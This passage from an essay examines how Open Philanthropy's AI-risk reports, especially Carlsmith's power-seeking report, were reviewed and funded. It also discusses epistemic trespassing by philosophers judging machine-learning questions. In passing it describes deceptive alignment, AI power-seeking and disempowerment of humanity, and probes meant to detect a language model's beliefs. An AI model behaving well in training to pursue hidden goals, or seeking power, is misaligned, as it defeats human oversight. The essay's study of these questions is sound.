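Journals also do less checking than outsiders may think. According to *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place*, journal review rarely prioritizes the accuracy of research, and journals typically do not require authors to report their work transparently enough for anyone to check it. The Carlsmith report, which gives a separate credence for each premise, is more transparent than many refereed papers.

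In some ways Open Philanthropy's procedure resembles a reform that philosophers have proposed for their own subject. *An Opportunity for Reforming Peer Review*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous (2024), describes a plan for an online archive that would host papers alongside comments and advice on them, with nobody anonymous. The philosophers behind the plan called it risky, and one of their concerns was the "Matthew effect", the tendency for people who are already famous to get most of the credit. The main difference is that their discussion would be open to the whole profession, whereas Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's reviewers itself.

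Thorstad gives a good reason to doubt that public discussion can replace refereeing. Review after publication works only if experts read the work, and he says most scholars neither read nor respond to the research that effective altruists publish outside journals. Carlsmith could not rely on philosophers to look at a long report on a foundation's website the way physicists can rely on other physicists to look at new papers online. Philosophers might have given him very few comments if Open Philanthropy had not asked for some.

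Thorstad's own preference for answering serious, peer-reviewed papers contributes to this problem. He told Into AI Safety that he became frustrated around 2021 because people kept asking him to respond to forum posts and online chats. He therefore chose to address the singularity hypothesis, which Chalmers and Bostrom had backed, although he thought it was already becoming less popular. As a result, his first journal article on AI risk dealt with an argument that the Carlsmith report does not use. He criticised the report in 2023, but on his blog. He says that nobody checks his posts and that a typical one takes him four hours, compared with four months for a typical paper.

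### Time, money and willing referees

The most common practical objection to journals is that they are slow. Thorstad first wanted to write about AI risk around 2021, and his paper on the singularity came out in 2024. If a journal had taken two years to publish Cotra's report, the report would have appeared with a median date that she had already abandoned. Delay matters less for Carlsmith's report, because most of its argument does not depend on the latest AI systems.

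In May and June 2026, participants in an online discussion considered a compromise in which effective altruist organisations would hire outside experts to review their drafts. The post that started the discussion, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026), proposed that the experts should preferably review research plans too, since they might spot a mistake before anyone had spent months on it. The author expected these reviews to make the research better and more persuasive to people outside the movement.

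A mathematician who took part liked the aim but not the service that the post recommended, which promised reviews within ten days. Journals usually give this mathematician 60 to 90 days for a review, and the whole process takes at least six months and sometimes years. The author had believed that the company belonged to the academic publisher Wiley, but the mathematician looked into this and found no sign of it. The author agreed that the company looked untrustworthy and corrected the post.

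The mathematician had spent 10 to 15 hours reviewing a recent paper and suggested $300–500 as a reasonable fee, which another participant thought too low. Even at several times that price, a dozen reviews would have cost Open Philanthropy very little compared with the $231,000 it agreed to pay for superforecasters. Finding people who are qualified, interested and available is harder. Academics generally review for journals as part of their jobs, without extra pay, and the mathematician would probably not have given up a weekend for the money.

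Another participant said that several organisations in the movement had tried conventional peer review and been disappointed, and gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. As this person remembered it, the institute concluded that getting one of its papers into a good journal had taken a long time, hardly improved the paper and brought little prestige. The participant admitted that this recollection might be wrong. Even if it is accurate, one organisation's experience with one paper is weak evidence against Ware's survey, in which the great majority of researchers thought that review had improved their work.

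One participant made a comment about Open Philanthropy itself that is more relevant to Thorstad's charge. The participant said that the foundation used to commission quite a number of academic reviews of its better-known reports, that some were unenthusiastic, and that it did not always act on them. The post's author replied that there was no point in commissioning reviews and then ignoring them. If the reviews are public, other people can still learn from them, but commissioning a review does not oblige the foundation to act on it.

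### The version in *Essays on Longtermism*

Oxford University Press published a shorter version of the Carlsmith report, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", as a chapter in the open-access collection *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Thorstad therefore helped to publish an argument whose conclusion he had once given a probability of 0.00002%. This is not inconsistent, because an editor can think an argument is wrong and still think it deserves a careful hearing. The book's contributors include both supporters and critics of longtermism.

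The book's announcement described it as the first peer-reviewed edited volume on longtermism. The editors do not appear to have explained publicly how the reviewing worked, including who the referees were, whether they reported on each chapter separately or whether they knew the authors' names. Hiding Carlsmith's name would have achieved little, because his argument had been online for about four years and any qualified referee would probably have recognised it.

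In its *CFP: Special Issue on Longtermism*, the journal Moral Philosophy and Politics promised double-blind refereeing, in which authors and referees do not know each other's names. It also said that its founding editors, not the guest editor, would run the process. This makes it harder for a guest editor to favour friends. Edited books may follow equally strict rules, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

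Now that the chapter has been published, critics can no longer say that Carlsmith's argument has never been peer reviewed, though they can still say that it gained its influence without peer review. Open Philanthropy had the full report, and could take it into account in its grantmaking, four years before the book came out. The review of the chapter also did not cover the material that Carlsmith cut, or Cotra's and Davidson's reports. The book answers the objection that no independent academic publisher had found the argument worth printing. It does not show that referees approved the probabilities, because they can recommend publishing a philosopher's work without agreeing with its conclusion.

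It also gives Thorstad and other academics something to respond to that meets the standard he described to the podcast. The next chapter, by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, is about deception, power and misaligned AI systems. When Thorstad began writing about AI risk, he thought only the singularity hypothesis had enough academic backing to deserve a reply, but that is no longer the case.

### A funder that pays for research on its own beliefs

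Even perfect peer review of individual reports would not address who decides which reports get written. In *Epistemics part 1* (2023), Thorstad describes three ways philanthropic money can distort research. It can make a topic look more respectable than it is, for example by paying for institutes at famous universities and prizes at major conferences. It can draw researchers towards topics the funder cares about. It can also shift the opinions researchers express. This needn't involve dishonesty, because a funder who rewards work that makes sense to them will tend to support people who agree with them.

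Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for years before its staff wrote these reports. If Carlsmith had concluded that the risk was negligible, he would have implied that his employer had wasted much of that funding. Open Philanthropy then chose people to review his work. Readers are right to be suspicious of the results when a drug company tests its own drug, and Open Philanthropy was in a similar position.

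The comparison is unfair to the foundation in one respect, because a drug company earns money if its drug appears to work, while Open Philanthropy earns nothing if AI turns out to be dangerous. A finding that AI was safe would have freed money for other causes that its staff valued. The foundation had good reasons to want the right answer, though its staff might still have been too ready to accept the answer they already believed.

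Half of the philosophers whose reviews Open Philanthropy published worked at an institute that it had helped to create. Thorstad and Tarsney were both at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when they reviewed the report. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, the institute started in 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and the promise of another £2 million from two private donors. The connection clearly did not make Thorstad and Tarsney agree, since their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

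AI safety researchers have few funders to choose from. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, estimated that funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024 and that about $136 million of this, or three-quarters, came from Open Philanthropy. Private investment in AI was hundreds of times larger. In the same interview, Thorstad complained that funders had come to take "AI safety" to mean preventing existential catastrophe. He thought this made it harder to get money or attention for other dangers, such as military uses of AI.

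### Pressure on critics

When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising research on existential risk, they reported that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. Some readers had tried to stop them from publishing it. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures might no longer get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

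Cremer and Kemp's account is about existential risk research in general, not the reviews of the Carlsmith report. It also gives only their side, and the scholars who warned them are anonymous. But fear of losing a grant can silence people even if the funder would never withdraw it. Several people told Cremer and Kemp that they agreed with the paper but would not have dared to write it. If that is common, a reader of public criticism will underestimate how much disagreement there is.

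Cremer and Kemp showed their paper to more than twenty reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical, and published the 28th version. They complained that people demanded far more evidence for their claims than for ideas that the effective altruism movement already accepted. Thorstad thinks that work by effective altruists gets too little review, whereas Cremer and Kemp's objection is that the community reviewed its critics very thoroughly but hardly examined its own assumptions.

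Open Philanthropy has also funded criticism of its own views. In March 2023 it launched a contest for work that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 entries and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. Several winners argued against the foundation's worries. One estimated that the probability of "deceptive alignment" is under 1% by default. In deceptive alignment, an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Another winner argued that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe, and a third argued that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

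The foundation gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The foundation had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future work. It may not have known the results when it decided on those grants, but it did know them when it gave the prize. In this case, a grantee received more money after producing unwelcome results.

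The contest is good evidence that the foundation was willing to reward criticism, but it did not remove the dependence that worried Cremer and Kemp. Open Philanthropy still decided which objections deserved a prize. Schukraft acknowledged how subjective this was, saying that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. A prize of $25,000 or $50,000 also does little for a young researcher who needs a job for the next ten years and thinks most possible employers rely on the same funder.

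### The critics' own money

Thorstad has taken money from the movement he criticises and lists the grants on his CV. They include $40,000 and £20,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism to support events and $24,460 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for a summer diversity programme. Under "refereeing", he lists repeated work for Open Philanthropy alongside journals such as *Mind* and *Noûs*. He was still employed by the Global Priorities Institute when he published his criticism of the foundation's reviews, and he moved to Vanderbilt two months later.

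Thorstad's blog, *Reflective Altruism*, also has a sponsor from the effective altruism community. On the funding website Manifund, Thorstad asked for $1,000 to cover two years of expenses such as web hosting. He warned possible donors that if they thought existential risk was very high, he might be "among the worst people ever born". He received more than he had asked for within twelve hours, and his CV gives the final amount as $2,000. The donor, Austin Chen, explained that he disagreed with Thorstad about many things but wanted someone to keep effective altruists honest. Chen particularly agreed with Thorstad about peer review.

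Thorstad's funding gives little reason to distrust his arguments. Money from effective altruists would more likely make him gentler towards their views than harsher, and most of it paid for events. His Templeton Foundation funding was for unrelated work. A sceptic could point out that philosophers build careers by publishing objections, so he had something to gain from finding fault with a well-known report, but Carlsmith's career also benefited from writing it. Knowing about these incentives helps a reader decide which claims to check first, but it can't settle whether a misaligned system would seek power.

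## When experts may judge outside their own field

The philosophers who criticised Open Philanthropy's reports were often judging questions about machine learning, a subject most of them had not trained in. Experts often do this, sometimes with bad results. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who judge questions in a field where they lack expertise. He gives the example of the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested this and did not find the effects he had described, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

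### What trespassers lack

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skill, or both. A chemist with opinions about vitamin C, for example, might understand clinical trials but not have read the relevant ones, or might have read them without being able to tell a good trial from a bad one. Experts in this sense can still be wrong, as Newton often was, even though he had the evidence and skills that the physics of his day required.

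Experts who realise they have trespassed have a reason to be less confident, even though the trespass is not evidence about the question itself. Similarly, someone who adds up a column of figures and then discovers she has a fever should trust her total less, although the fever doesn't change the correct total. Ballantyne leaves open how much confidence a trespasser should lose. He doesn't object to experts investigating questions in other fields, as long as they don't become confident too easily.

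Experts who trespass on other fields often don't notice they are doing it. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning-Kruger effect: people who know little about a subject tend to overlook their mistakes because they lack the knowledge needed to recognise them. Success in one's own field can make this worse. Plato has Socrates describe Athenian craftsmen who, because they were good at their trades, thought themselves wise about other important matters too.

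This explanation relies on psychology, which is also outside Ballantyne's field, but he has worked with David Dunning, a psychologist who helped discover the effect. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2018) describes coordinated projects in which Dunning's team studies what leads people to trespass and Ballantyne studies how to evaluate trespassing.

### The defences a trespasser can offer

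Ballantyne presumes that a trespasser has gone wrong unless there is good reason to think otherwise, and he considers three possible reasons. One is that the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question. He rejects astrology for this reason, although astrologers have skills that he lacks. But outsiders dismiss fields too easily, and many philosophers have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own specialty was a waste of time.

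Experts who judge a question outside their own field may also claim that evidence from their field settles it. They then have to explain why the specialists are still arguing about it.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. He doubts this, mainly because of experiments on what psychologists call transfer. In one study, schoolboys fired a BB gun at a target under water. Boys who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted better when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure.

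People can also apply a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

In a more encouraging study, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high-school students inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, at the start of the American Revolution. The specialists in American history did better than the other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the students. All of the historians, whatever their period, considered what each witness could have known and might have wanted readers to believe, while the students relied on their own life experience.

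Skills that transfer perfectly to another field don't give a trespasser the evidence they lack. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but add that a trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer. For example, a chemist who can read a clinical trial may still not know that most specialists consider the team behind it careless.

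### Belief, assertion and authority

Critics disagree with Ballantyne about what is wrong with trespassing. He thinks the fault lies in the belief. His principle applies to experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills, and Pauling apparently never recognised that he lacked them.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, thinks that an account of trespassing should also cover experts who don't acknowledge that they are trespassing, and should explain why their expertise matters. He argues that trespassing abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. For example, Linus Pauling's two Nobel Prizes gave people a reason to listen when he recommended vitamin C, while they would have had little reason to listen to a neighbour with no scientific training.

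Mikkel Gerken focuses on what experts say. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta 2022) discusses his guideline that when listeners might mistake an expert's remark outside their field for expert testimony, the expert should make clear that it isn't. In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming and asks about its effects on marine life, which she does not study. She should say so before she answers.

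Suppose a chemist believes in vitamin C but never mentions it. Ballantyne would still object to the belief, but Gerken's and DiPaolo's objections would not apply, because the chemist has not misled anyone or abused his authority. If he goes on television and says, "I'm not a doctor, but I think this works," he has followed Gerken's guideline. Ballantyne's objection remains, because the belief is no better supported. DiPaolo's might too, if viewers trust the chemist anyway because of his prizes. Ballantyne's objection matters most to someone who wants to know whether vitamin C works, because a disclaimer does not make the claim more reliable.

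Satta argues that expert witnesses should not make any claims that require expertise they don't have, even with a disclaimer. He reasons that jurors may forget the disclaimer after hours of testimony, and that a court's decision to let someone testify as an expert is itself a reason to believe that person.

Scientists find it hard to say where their expertise ends. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one interviewee was troubled by people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying which subjects they are experts in. Others suggested that scientific training might let them speak about neighbouring fields with far more expertise than a layperson, though less than a specialist.

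### Questions that belong to several fields

Working out what killed the dinosaurs takes evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four. Ballantyne calls questions like this "hybridized". A geologist and a palaeontologist who are each confident of the full answer may both be trespassing. If so, the geologist can't show that the palaeontologist's answer is worse by accusing them of trespassing.

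Ballantyne thinks that when a question extends into another field, experts should usually either learn that field or confine themselves to a narrower question. When scientists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to judge how it affected the debate. Other philosophers could limit themselves to asking whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. But Ballantyne points out that even this question now draws on experiments about people's intuitions and on the philosophy of science.

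Experts can also make conditional claims. A philosopher might say that *if* neuroscientists are right that the brain settles a decision before the person is aware of it, then a certain theory of free will is false. Ballantyne counts such a claim as within the philosopher's own field. Neuroscientists must still establish the condition before anyone can conclude that the theory is false, so the answer depends on several people's work.

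Ballantyne recommends working with experts from the other fields to put the parts together. He compares this to getting a right of way across someone's land. If a neuroscientist checks a philosopher's answer and finds it plausible, the philosopher has more reason to believe it. But the philosopher may not be able to tell whether this neuroscientist's views are typical.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders who try to work out which of two experts to trust are doing something very close to trespassing. For example, someone might distrust an expert who has a financial interest in the question. But the rival expert may have interests too, and judging which of them is more compromised takes expertise.

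Other writers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of outsiders. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some significant scientific discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stick to their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. These are good objections to a total ban on trespassing, but Ballantyne doesn't propose one. He suspects people have to trespass to answer most important questions. A list of successful trespassers also doesn't show how often trespassing succeeds, because people tend to forget the failures.

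### Undercutting and rebutting

How much an outsider needs to know may depend on the kind of criticism they make. They can undercut a claim by showing that the argument for it fails, or rebut it by showing that it is false or improbable.

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that the butler committed a murder, and a fingerprint on the knife raises this to 90%. If the laboratory then admits it mixed up its samples, the detective should go back to 20%. The mix-up undercuts the case against the butler, but it is not evidence that he is innocent. If a reliable witness saw him in another city at the time, that rebuts the accusation, and the probability should fall to nearly zero.

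Undercutting can require very little knowledge of the subject. An argument is invalid if its premises could be true and its conclusion false, and a logician can sometimes recognise an invalid argument without knowing what its words mean. In a footnote about Socrates, who exposed contradictions in other people's beliefs, Ballantyne similarly writes that recognising that someone's statements are inconsistent may not require any trespassing.

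Satta describes a criminal trial that is a good test of this idea. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner in Texas who had HIV, spat twice in a guard's face, and a jury convicted him of attempted murder. Under Texas law, attempted murder required an act that could have caused the guard's death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, so the spitting could not have killed him.

The prosecution called three witnesses as experts on HIV:

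- Mark Dowell, an infectious diseases physician, testified that doctors were uncertain whether saliva could transmit the virus. He said that the virus had developed in saliva in 3 out of 55 instances in one study, and that the chance of transmission was low but not zero.
- Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no medical training, said that most experts agreed there had been about ten cases of transmission through saliva.
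- Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon who had researched AIDS on her own, also said that there were documented cases.

Someone who knew nothing about viruses could still have seen that the argument from Dowell's testimony to a conviction confuses two meanings of "could". A person who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded may say that it could go off, but if the gun is empty, pulling the trigger could not have killed anyone. Similarly, doctors' uncertainty about whether saliva transmits HIV does not show that it can. Satta notices the same ambiguity in Dowell's evidence. An outsider could also have seen that Dowell and Cameron contradicted each other about what experts believed, though not which of them was right.

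The defence needed a virologist to rebut the claim. Richard Pollard, who directed a university virology laboratory, testified that nobody had ever shown that saliva could transmit HIV. He said the virus in saliva is inactive, and he gave other explanations for the cases Cameron and Day had mentioned.

But some of Pollard's evidence was itself undercutting. Finding another explanation for an alleged case of transmission removes a reason to believe that transmission happens, but does not show that it is impossible. An outsider could not have supplied those explanations or known what to make of the 3 instances out of 55, which one juror might find alarming and another irrelevant. Deciding which juror is right requires knowing whether virus that develops in saliva in a laboratory could infect someone.

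The idea that undercutting is easy faces a serious objection. Most scientific arguments rest on evidence that makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, so they are not meant to be logically valid. A critic who calls the evidence insufficient has to know how strong such evidence usually is and which assumptions specialists leave unstated because they tested them long ago. A critic who says that *nobody* has given a good argument for a claim also has to know what people in the field have written.

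Critics of Canada's breast-screening guidelines think that a lack of this knowledge affected the advice women received. In *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, they point out that kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018, and that its teams included no radiologist, oncologist or breast surgeon. Specialists contributed mainly by filling in an emailed form. A defender of the panel could answer that kidney specialists can also assess a clinical trial, and have less of a professional stake in screening than radiologists do. That is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the statistics are correct, but it is less convincing if the question is whether a trial's X-ray images were good enough to detect cancer.

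### Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning

Philosophers do well on reasoning tests, but good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed existing research and added new findings. They found that philosophers were on average more reflective, more open-minded and better at logical reasoning than other people, but found no good evidence that studying philosophy had made them so.

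Students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the population average on a test of questions that people often get wrong by answering too quickly. One question of this type is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100.

The same two researchers then tried to separate the effect of studying philosophy from existing differences between students who choose it and those who don't. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), they analysed surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, when they arrived, and some also reported their graduate, or law, school admissions test scores at the end of their final year. Later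 groups answered questions about their intellectual habits at both points.

Philosophy majors did better partly because students with stronger verbal skills were more likely to choose the subject. A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. But after adjusting for such differences, Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophy majors outscored every other major on three of five measures: verbal reasoning, the law school test (which is mostly about logic) and a questionnaire about habits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour. They did not rank first in mathematical reasoning or on a questionnaire about openness to other people's views.

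This is better evidence than a simple comparison of final scores, because family background and schooling would mostly have affected the scores on arrival too. It is still weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned students to subjects at random and the students reported their own test scores. In a short article about the study, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose that the American Philosophical Association, which already advertises philosophy students' high scores, supported the research with a grant. They also say their measures can't show whether philosophy majors go on to use their abilities to pursue truth or personal gain.

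The results suggest that philosophy students become better at the kind of reasoning that would have exposed the two meanings of "could" in the Weeks trial. They are much weaker evidence that philosophers can judge what 3 instances out of 55 show about HIV. A logic question on the law school test includes all the information needed to answer it, whereas a juror at the trial also needed to know about viruses. Ballantyne quotes the psychologist Deanna Kuhn as saying that students' gains in critical thinking mostly do not extend beyond the setting where they learned it. A more direct test would adapt Wineburg's study of historians by giving philosophers and other graduates the same unfamiliar scientific papers and comparing their judgments with those of specialists.

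## Which of the philosophers' criticisms their training supports

Levinstein decided that he needed to study computer science before he could say much about AI. Winans (2022), in *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*, reports that Levinstein had won a Mellon grant to do so, and quotes him as saying "I need to understand how these algorithms really work". One of his examples was COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. A 2016 report found that it rated Black Americans as more likely to reoffend than similar white Americans. The program did not use race explicitly, but it used facts correlated with race, such as whether an offender's parents had been to jail. Levinstein argued that nobody can judge whether such a program is fair from ethics alone, because the answer also depends on the algorithm and the data.

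Some of the philosophers' criticisms of the Open Philanthropy reports require more knowledge of AI than others. A philosopher can find a gap in an argument without ever having used an AI system, but needs to know something about how language models work to judge what GPT-4o's answers are evidence of.

### Finding a gap in an argument

Thorstad's objection that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization requires the least technical knowledge. Throughout their training, philosophers practise testing inferences like this by looking for a case in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. For example, more power might help every agent in a population achieve its goals, but the agents might not pursue it because they dislike having power. The inference therefore needs another premise, perhaps that agents usually pursue whatever would help them. No discovery about machine learning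 could make the original inference valid.

But whether the missing premise is true of AI systems depends on how training shapes them, which a philosophy degree doesn't cover. Thorstad partly acknowledges this when he writes that "technical assumptions about system architecture" may be crucial to some arguments about power-seeking, and that others need assumptions about how an agent learns.

In 2023 he came close to saying that nobody had filled the gap, a claim that also requires knowing the literature. He is more careful in his 2026 paper, where he calls the versions he discusses "representative of many, though perhaps not all arguments". He can support this narrower claim by reading what the defenders have written, and he cites machine-learning papers as well as philosophical ones.

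Noticing an ambiguity also takes less knowledge than resolving it. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel questioned what Carlsmith meant by "an AI system" that could automate engineering. Thousands of people with different skills worked on the International Space Station, using many pieces of software. The AI that replaced them might be one large neural network or many separate parts working together. If it were many parts, Garfinkel thought any danger might come from the way developers had connected them, and keeping people involved would be a more promising precaution.

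Carlsmith agreed that his abstract terms might mislead, but was not sure how much this mattered. He compared the problem to predicting what Google will do. Google is an agent in some sense, but someone who treated it as a very big human being would get a lot wrong. A careful reader of any background could have noticed that "system" covers both possibilities, though someone who builds AI systems can better judge which is more likely.

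### Checking a theorem

Turner's theorems about power-seeking look more technical, but decision theorists already use much of the mathematics needed to follow them. Gallow and Tarsney specialise in decision theory, and Thorstad works on rationality.

In one of Thorstad's examples, swapping two of an agent's values makes it enter a room on the right instead of shutting down. A reader can check this without knowing how AI training works.

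Thorstad points out that it is hard to assess in the model whether training could easily have produced the agent with the swapped values, because the model "does not model value learning or training environments". His philosophical training supports this criticism, which is about what follows from the model's assumptions.

He then goes further and says that a superintelligent agent whose moral learning and training data were imperfect could still reliably conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. He cites no machine-learning evidence in that passage for this prediction about how a future machine would learn. It may be true, but his knowledge of rational choice gives a reader little reason to accept it.

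Turner, a specialist who proved the theorems with his colleagues, has since become much more critical of arguments for AI risk himself. His view on whether the theorems show that real AI systems would disempower people is fairly close to that of the philosopher, an outsider to the field.

### Interpreting a model's answers

Thorstad drew conclusions from GPT-4o's answers about curing cancer, which requires a different kind of knowledge. Besides his own conversation with the model, he cited the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who have stressed how well language models understand morality, and he invited readers to try the question on a model of their choice.

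Asking more models would not remove the main difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not look inside itself for the answer. It only has to produce a reasonable reply that fits its training. Anything in the question can affect the reply, so better-worded questions would not solve the problem. With people, we can compare what they say with what they do. Someone who says that the stock market will crash but keeps buying shares probably doesn't believe it. In 2023 language models only produced text, so researchers had much less to compare. They have more now that AI agents use software and carry out tasks, but Thorstad's test was only a conversation.

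Levinstein and Herrmann also investigated whether researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings instead of asking it. They used a "probe", a small program that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence is true. They trained probes on thousands of statements that people had labelled true or false, then tested the probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta.

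The probes were right about 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject they had not seen in training. But when the researchers put "not" into the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than chance. When they trained new probes on the original scientific facts and negated sentences about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something that usually goes along with truth in simple sentences, rather than the model's representation of truth.

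A second method, which needed no labels, used a probe to find a pattern that classified one statement in each pair of opposites as true and the other as false. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short online version of the paper, reports that the probe's accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In it, the two researchers describe themselves as "philosophers, not ML people".

Levinstein and Herrmann's philosophical training helped them design the test. Under formal theories of belief, someone who is confident in a statement should doubt its negation, so a probe that has found a model's beliefs should still work on sentences containing "not". Running the test took technical skill and help from specialists. Levinstein and Herrmann thank the computer scientists behind the first method for their code and data, and the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers. Open Philanthropy paid for some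 of Levinstein's work.

The paper came out in the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies*, but machine-learning researchers have read it too. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), which appeared in November, cites it. The citation suggests that these researchers consider the paper part of their subject, though not necessarily that they agree with it.

Levinstein is therefore well qualified to judge how much a model's answers about itself can be relied on, and his view counts against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o. Thorstad has published nothing comparable. His test was reasonable as the illustration he presented it as, but neither his training nor his later work supports the prediction he drew from it.

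Tarsney's work on AI is closer to traditional philosophy. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), he argues that people should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than they apply to one another, and he proposes definitions of deception and manipulation to support those standards. He says in a Foresight Institute profile, *Christian Tarsney*, that he is also interested in how to define power-seeking and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it). This work qualifies him to say what would count as a deceptive or power-seeking system, but finding out how often real systems behave that way would take experiments.

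### Putting numbers on the future

A formal epistemologist such as Levinstein can check whether someone's credences are consistent with one another. For example, he could notice that a reviewer had multiplied probabilities that were not conditional on the earlier premises. This skill doesn't help him much in deciding whether the probability of building APS systems by 2070 is 10% or 75%.

Wallace's training doesn't help much with that question either. His website, *David Wallace*, lists no research on AI. A physicist can follow an argument about the limits of computer hardware, but the date also depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much companies spend. Machine-learning researchers know much more about these things, although their forecasts of AI progress have often been poor too.

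The reviewers from computing also gave low estimates of the risk. The anonymous software engineer gave 2%, the same as Wallace, and the anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%. A reader who dismissed Thorstad's 0.00002% because he is a philosopher would need a different reason to dismiss the computer scientist's estimate.

The computer scientist shared Thorstad's doubts about the disempowerment premise, putting it far below 1%, while Thorstad gave it 0.5%. But the engineer gave alignment difficulty 80%, compared with Thorstad's 0.1%. The computer scientist gave no figure for that premise, and the next lowest after Thorstad's was Garfinkel's 15%. Two anonymous reviewers are too few to represent their profession, and a computer scientist need not be an expert on machine learning.

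Wallace, a physicist without experience in AI, was optimistic partly because he thought that building an APS system would require understanding its goals. The engineer, who worked in the field, also shared this reason for optimism, and thought that developers might need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they could make those systems more capable.

### The authors' own qualifications

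A rule that only people trained in machine learning may judge these questions would apply to the people who wrote the reports as well as to their critics.

| Person | Training or main field | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Doctorate in philosophy | Power-seeking report; later, the character of Anthropic's Claude models |
| Cotra | Degree in electrical engineering and computer science | Timelines report |
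| Davidson | Physics and philosophy | Takeoff report and other forecasting work |
| Levinstein | Doctorate in philosophy, with a minor in mathematics as an undergraduate | Experiments on language models; later, work at Anthropic |
| Tarsney | Ethics and decision theory | Papers on deceptive AI and power-seeking |
| Thorstad | Philosophy of rationality; longtermism | Papers on power-seeking and the singularity |
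| Wallace | Doctorate in physics, then philosophy of physics | None listed on his website |

The rule would exclude the Carlsmith report along with the philosophers' objections to it. Carlsmith's main qualification is closer to those of Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad than to an engineer's. Only Cotra has a degree in computing, and the philosophers have written little about her report.

A defender of the reports could answer that Carlsmith did not need to be an expert himself, because he was reporting what better-informed people thought. He talked to technical researchers and used their work. On timelines, he relied on expert opinion and on reports by Cotra and Davidson, according to Garfinkel's summary for Open Philanthropy.

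This defends his first premise well, but it is less helpful for the premises about power-seeking, which Thorstad attacks. According to the same summary, the report's argument that a system with faulty objectives would seek power is essentially the traditional one from instrumental convergence. Philosophers and AI theorists developed that argument by thinking about what agents would do, and neither a survey of experts about dates nor a projection of computing costs could support it. Carlsmith used technical work when he discussed how hard it is to give a system the right objectives, but Thorstad also uses it when he discusses the agent that collected keys and ignored chests.

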